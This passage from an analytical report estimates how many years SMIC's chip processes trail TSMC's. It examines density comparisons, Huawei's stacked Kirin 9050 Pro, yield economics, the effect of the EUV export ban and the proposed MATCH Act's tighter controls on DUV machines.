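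|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N+2 | 2023 | 5 years |
| N6 | 2020 | N+3 | 2025 | 5 years |
| N5 | 2020 | None confirmed by December 2026 | None | More than 6 years |

The table compares processes mainly by density. It takes no account of yield or cost, where SMIC is further behind.

Comparing SMIC's N+3 with N6 slightly understates SMIC's lag. TSMC introduced N6 as a cheaper improvement on N7 in the same year as the far denser N5, so N6 was never its best process. TSMC's N7+ had offered about the same density as N6 in 2019, six years before N+3.

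"About five years" is the low end of a range, because it measures the lag when SMIC introduces a new process, and the lag then grows until the next one. In December 2024, when Fouquet spoke to NRC, SMIC's best process was still N+2, which matched what TSMC had begun making more than six years earlier. The lag fell to five or six years with the Mate 80, then rose to six or seven by December 2026.

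Even the high end is well below Fouquet's figure, which would mean that SMIC's chips in December 2024 were at best level with the leading chipmakers' chips of 2014. The densest logic process of 2014 was Intel's 14 nm, with about 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre by Intel's own count. SMIC's N+2 had about two and a half times as many. Fouquet's estimate was therefore too high by at least three years for the chips China was making at the time.

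But the lag may soon grow. Ahmad and Wagner outline a hypothetical SMIC process, which they call N+4, that could match N5's density without EUV. SMIC would have to shorten its cells by another 13%, move the gates 3 nm closer together and use quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. They consider each step plausible but expect the combination to take longer than the 27 months SMIC took to move from N+2 to N+3. Even if it took only 27 months, N+4 would reach the market in early 2028, nearly eight years after TSMC's N5. Any further delay would bring the lag closer to Fouquet's minimum of 10 years.

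A Chinese chip that matches N5 could arrive sooner. Huawei said in October 2026 that it had begun testing its Kirin processor for 2027, though it has not said which process the chip uses. If the Kirin matches N5, the lag would be about seven years.

### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

Huawei is stacking chips as an alternative to making finer patterns. The Kirin 9050 Pro consists of two chips bonded face to face, with tens of thousands of vertical connections carrying power and signals through the lower one. A lab cut the processor open for the Chinese technology channel Geekerwan. Bùi reported in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper chip, which does most of the computing, is made with N+3, and the lower chip, which holds memory and connections to the rest of the phone, is made with N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed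 the processes.

Huawei says this raised density from about 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The Chinese technology site 快科技 said that was close to the density of TSMC's first 3 nm process. If the comparison were fair, the chip lag would shrink to about four years, since TSMC began volume production of 3 nm chips at the end of 2022.

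The comparison is unfair. Huawei's figure for the older chip is already 37% higher than the SemiAnalysis measurement, so the two figures must use different counting methods. Huawei also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Including both areas would reduce the density from 238 million to 119 million transistors per square millimetre, which is less than Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Ahmad and Wagner calculated that, by Huawei's method, a stacked AMD data-centre chip made by TSMC would have 460 million per square millimetre in 2026, while Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million.

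Stacking still makes a better phone because signals travel shorter distances, so the chip can do the same work with less power. Huawei claims that power use falls by 41% for the main processor cores and 58% for graphics at equal performance. But the technique uses more silicon for each phone, and it doesn't improve SMIC's ability to print small features.

### Other estimates of the gap

In *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, published four months before Fouquet's interview, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies were roughly five years behind in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips. That is about the same lag as in the table. It is also the outside estimate most directly comparable with the chip lag, because it concerns manufacturing rather than product performance. The foundation receives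 funding from technology companies and argues for stronger US industrial policy, so it has some reason to stress how close China is.

Estimates based on phones tend to be lower. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the processors in three-year-old Android flagships. Its graphics are slightly faster than those of Qualcomm's 2022 Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, but the best current phones are about two and a half times faster on the same test. It is much further behind in power consumption. One of Apple's small, low-power cores does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so Apple's core is more than five times as efficient.

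The three-year gap is smaller than SMIC's process would suggest, and SemiAnalysis gives Huawei's designers part of the credit. A phone's speed depends on the chip's design and number of cores as well as its manufacturing, so it is a poor measure of how far behind the factory is.

The brokerage Bernstein also estimated that Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro is about three years behind Apple's processors, down from four for Huawei's previous chip. According to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026), the new processor beat Apple's A17 Pro from 2023 in a test that uses all the cores at once. Such tests favour chips with many cores, and Bernstein attributed the improvement to Huawei's design rather than to a finer process.

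In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* that the company's individual AI chips were one generation behind those of the United States. He said Huawei could make up for this by linking many chips together. Ren did not define "generation", but Nvidia has tended to release a new one every two years or so, which would make the gap about two years. He was speaking during US-China trade talks, when it suited Huawei to suggest that US controls had achieved little. But he also said that Americans exaggerated Huawei's achievements, which suggests he was not only trying to make the company look strong.

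Jensen Huang of Nvidia has described a smaller gap than anyone else. He told reporters in Washington in April 2025 that China was "right behind us", and in September he said it was "nanoseconds behind". Huang was talking about competition in AI and AI chips, where China's engineers, software and energy supply all count, and he gave no estimate for manufacturing. He was also campaigning for permission to sell Nvidia's chips in China, arguing that export controls would hand the market to Huawei, which is plausible only if Huawei is close behind Nvidia.

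## Where the estimates conflict and what the controls changed

SMIC's chips can stay five to seven years behind while China's toolmakers are about 20 years behind, but only if SMIC keeps finding ways to print smaller features with ASML's DUV machines. Otherwise its chips will fall further behind until China has its own EUV machines.

### Whether SMIC can keep shrinking its chips without EUV

The losses from multi-patterning grow with the number of steps. If every step ruins one chip in a thousand, 100 extra steps ruin almost 10% of them. Alignment errors also add up. If a machine places each pattern within 2 nm of its target, two patterns can be misaligned by up to 4 nm. The self-aligned method that SMIC seems to use for its finest wires avoids some of this error, because the thickness of a film sets the spacing between wires. But the masks that cut the wires to length still have to line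 up with them, and the gaps between the wires are only about 10 nm wide.

Intel's 10 nm process, which used quadruple patterning instead of EUV, reached volume production in 2019, about three years late. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, blamed much of the delay on multi-patterning. SMIC's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is tighter than Intel's 36 nm.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could develop two further processes without EUV, the hypothetical N+4 and N+5. For N+4, SMIC could shorten its cells by cutting the wiring tracks in each from five to four and halving the spacing between the cell's two types of transistor. Both changes make the cell harder to wire and manufacture. N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel does with 18A, and reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC would have to learn to thin its wafers and align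 patterns on the back with those on the front. After N+5, Ahmad and Wagner expect ordinary shrinking to become increasingly unattractive.

If SMIC keeps to the pace that would bring N+4 in early 2028, N+5 will follow in spring 2030. N+5 would be denser than TSMC's N5 process from 2020 but less dense than its 3 nm process from 2022, so the chip lag would be eight to ten years, or longer if N+4 is late. Without EUV, SMIC could therefore fall into Fouquet's range by about 2030 even with steady progress.

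Huawei hopes to avoid this by stacking chips. Its density targets, which count the transistors in every layer, rise from 215 million per square millimetre in 2030 to 295 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner think a 37% jump in one year implies a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV or very aggressive use of DUV. Huawei also wants to raise the clock speed of its fastest phone core from 2.75 GHz to about 5 GHz by 2031. It is testing cores at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz in the lab, but the faster ones exist only as designs, simulations or plans.

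Stacking can also make a low yield worse. If Huawei bonded untested chips in pairs and half of the chips worked, only a quarter of the pairs would work. Testing the chips first avoids most of that loss but adds cost.

SMIC's gap to TSMC is growing in generations and probably in efficiency, but it has not clearly widened in density. When SMIC's N+2 process reached phones in 2023, TSMC's best process was 3 nm, two full generations ahead. By the time N+3 arrived in late 2025, TSMC was starting volume production at 2 nm, three generations ahead. N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2, while TSMC advertises a density gain of at least 15% for 2 nm over its improved 3 nm process, though that figure is for a typical chip and not for logic alone. TSMC also advertises a 25 to 30% cut in power at the same speed, partly from a new kind of transistor that SMIC doesn't have. Power consumption was already the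 Kirin 9030's greatest weakness.

The first good test of N+4 will be a teardown of the Kirin chip that Huawei plans for 2027. If it still uses N+3, SMIC will have made no visible advance in printing smaller features for about two years.

### What a working phone chip leaves out

A phone on sale proves that SMIC can make a chip, but not how many it has to throw away. Yield depends on the size of the chip as well as the quality of the process. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random on the wafer and any one of them ruins a chip:

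yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

This example assumes that a wafer costs $10,000 to process, which is an invented round number. The wafer has room for about 450 chips of 140 mm², the size of the Kirin 9030, or about 90 chips of 600 mm², a typical size for AI chips. The table compares a process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about what a mature process achieves, with a hypothetical process that has 0.5.

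| Defects per cm² | Phone chip yield | Cost per good phone chip | AI chip yield | Cost per good AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | $26 | 55% | $200 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $45 | 5% | $2,200 |

The worse process makes the phone chip less than twice as expensive but the AI chip eleven times as expensive. Huawei could absorb an extra $19 per flagship phone, but a 5% yield is too low to build an AI business on. Real AI chips do better than this model predicts because designers include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones, but a process can still be good enough for phones long before it is good enough for large AI chips.

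SMIC and Huawei don't publish their yields. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest Ascend AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. That improvement alone would have halved the cost of a good chip.

Huawei also makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in about a year. He counted the two chips in each processor separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million processors, 15 times Kessler's maximum for Huawei. Each processor was roughly three times as fast as Huawei's best chip, which puts Huawei's total computing power at about 2% of Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think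 tank, estimated 5% for 2025 and expected the share to fall to 2% by 2027. Kessler was defending the controls and McGuire wants them tightened, but Huawei would still be far behind if the true figures were several times theirs.

Lithography probably wasn't the main limit on Huawei's AI processor output in 2025. Huawei's best AI processor that year contained two large chips, so 200,000 processors needed 400,000 chips. At a 40% yield, a wafer gives about 36 good chips, so the year's output would need around 11,000 wafers. Outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity at around 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Even if the true capacity was much lower, Huawei's AI chips needed only a small part of it. AI processors also need special fast memory, which China struggled to make and could no longer freely import. Huawei also had a stock of TSMC-made AI chips, which it had obtained through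 an intermediary. Its AI chip output is therefore a poor measure of how far the EUV ban has set SMIC back.

Companies other than SMIC can also add capacity. Ahmad and Wagner write that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to a rival foundry, Hua Hong. Fouquet conceded to Semafor in November 2026 that older machines can help make AI chips, within limits. Linking many slower processors together, as Ren Zhengfei suggested, works as long as China can afford the chips and the electricity.

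A reliable yield figure would show how far SMIC trails TSMC's 7 nm family in cost, but no teardown can provide one, because a working chip looks the same whether most of the chips on its wafer worked or only a few did.

### How much of the gap the EUV ban caused

SMIC was about four years behind TSMC before the EUV ban had any effect. TSMC began volume production at 28 nm in 2011 and SMIC in 2015, at first with a simpler version. TSMC's 16 nm process followed in 2015 and SMIC's comparable 14 nm process in late 2019. Neither company used EUV for these processes.

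SMIC was about five years behind TSMC at 7 nm, or four at most if its earlier N+1 process, which was shipping by 2022, counts as equivalent to TSMC's N7. TSMC also made N7 without EUV, so the EUV ban can't directly explain why SMIC was late. The ban's visible effect on SMIC's chips up to 2023 was therefore a delay of zero to one year.

The ban may still be effective, because EUV matters more with each generation, and N5 was the first process for which TSMC relied on it heavily. If SMIC had kept its old lag of four or five years, it would have matched N5 in 2024 or 2025, but it had not done so by December 2026. If N+4 arrives in early 2028, SMIC will be three to four years later than its earlier lag implied. That delay is the best available estimate of the ban's effect on chips, and it is well short of 10 years.

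Other restrictions contributed to that delay. The United States put SMIC on a trade blacklist in December 2020, and in October 2022 it restricted sales to China of many other kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment. Both would have slowed SMIC even if it had owned EUV machines.

SMIC might not have used EUV quickly even without the ban. It had reportedly ordered only one machine, and a foundry needs many for volume production. TSMC, Samsung and Intel spent years learning to use EUV with ASML's engineers on site. If SMIC had needed until 2026 or 2027 to match TSMC's N5 process with EUV, the ban would have delayed it by only one or two years so far.

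The controls may even have helped SMIC in one respect. When Huawei lost access to TSMC, SMIC gained a large customer that had excellent chip designers and no alternative foundry. Without Huawei, SMIC might have had less reason to pay for a difficult 7 nm process.

The strongest reason to think these estimates are too low is that the lag could have shrunk without the ban. China was spending heavily on its chip industry, and followers sometimes catch up once they can buy the same tools as the leaders. But SMIC could buy those tools for 28 nm and 14 nm, and its lag stayed at about four years.

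### Whether tighter controls would widen the gap

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would extend the restrictions from EUV to the DUV machines that SMIC depends on. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office, the original bill would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools anywhere in China. It would also have restricted exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Tom's Hardware reported that the sponsors later dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would apply American rules to foreign machines that contain US technology.

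The bill was close to passing by early December 2026. Supporters had begun trying in July to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's was still in committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three bills. Faisal also wrote that negotiators had softened the servicing ban, so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with US permission. Congress had not yet voted on the combined text. If it becomes law at the end of December, the deadline for allies will fall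 around the end of May 2027.

The case for the bill starts from the fact that SMIC reached N+3 with imported machines. China has no other large source of immersion machines, so a ban would limit how many advanced wafers it can make. McGuire, one of several analysts whom Baumgartner's office quotes, says that gaps between US and allied rules have let China buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, argues that foreign suppliers undermine the purpose of the controls when they follow looser rules than American suppliers do. He favours approaching allies first and imposing rules on them only if that fails.

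ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, as Zhang reported. Fouquet and Frank Rohmund of Zeiss have also argued that strict controls are counterproductive. All three work for companies with sales at stake. Dutch members of parliament also warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

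The Dutch government has concentrated on a different objection, that Washington has no right to make Dutch export policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online, a Chinese state source (2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). These statements are not evidence about how fast China would catch up.

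The most detailed argument against cutting off service comes from *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years of experience in lithography. The engineer estimates that China has about 350 immersion machines worth more than $25 billion, and argues that if ASML stopped servicing them, Chinese engineers would be free to maintain the machines themselves and copy them part by part. They would also gain access to operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the chipmakers who own the machines can't see. The engineer also thinks continued sales keep Chinese rivals out of the market, because even Nikon, whose immersion machines the engineer considers as good as ASML's, can't get them into advanced factories. A Chinese newcomer would have even less chance while ASML is still selling.

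Chiu (2026) takes the opposite view of servicing in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, arguing that China's new immersion machines are not ready for production and that continued American and allied servicing is speeding up their progress. This could happen if, for example, toolmakers test their machines in factories that foreign engineers keep running. Chiu also thinks the United States could respond under its existing rules.

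The two estimates differ partly over what Chinese engineers can already learn. They have had ASML's immersion machines for years, and the Shenzhen project strips older ones for parts. A machine still under contract can be copied too, though few chipmakers would take apart one they need for production. The operating data is probably more valuable than the hardware, but people outside ASML can't easily judge how much of it Chinese engineers could extract.

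The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors say it should deny China tools "they cannot build themselves" (*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, Sen. Pete Ricketts's office, 2026). Immersion DUV only just meets that standard, since Shanghai Aishengna's first machines are already in trials. If UBS is right that volume production is two to five years away, a ban would have its full effect for only a few years, and Chinese toolmakers would have guaranteed customers during that time. If @lithos_graphein is right that China will still be unable to make immersion machines by 2030, a ban would hurt SMIC for longer, but it would also be less urgent.

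A complete cutoff would probably hurt China's chipmakers first. Chiu estimates that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. Aishengna plans to make about 20 a year in 2027, and at that rate it would need 17 years to replace them all. It could expand much faster with SMIC as a committed buyer, but its machines would still have to become as accurate and reliable as ASML's. For several years, SMIC would probably have fewer working machines and move more slowly to its next process. Chinese toolmakers would gain customers, experience and perhaps ASML's designs, so China's lag in chipmaking machines would shrink sooner than it would without a cutoff.

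The EUV ban is only weak evidence of how large that second effect would be. China's most intensive work on lithography began after the ban, but the dates of its machines so far suggest it has moved at most modestly faster than ASML did. An immersion ban would create more pressure, because SMIC could work around the lack of EUV but cannot make advanced chips without immersion DUV. If US officials approve most servicing requests under the softened bill, SMIC will keep its existing machines running and will mainly lose the ability to buy more.
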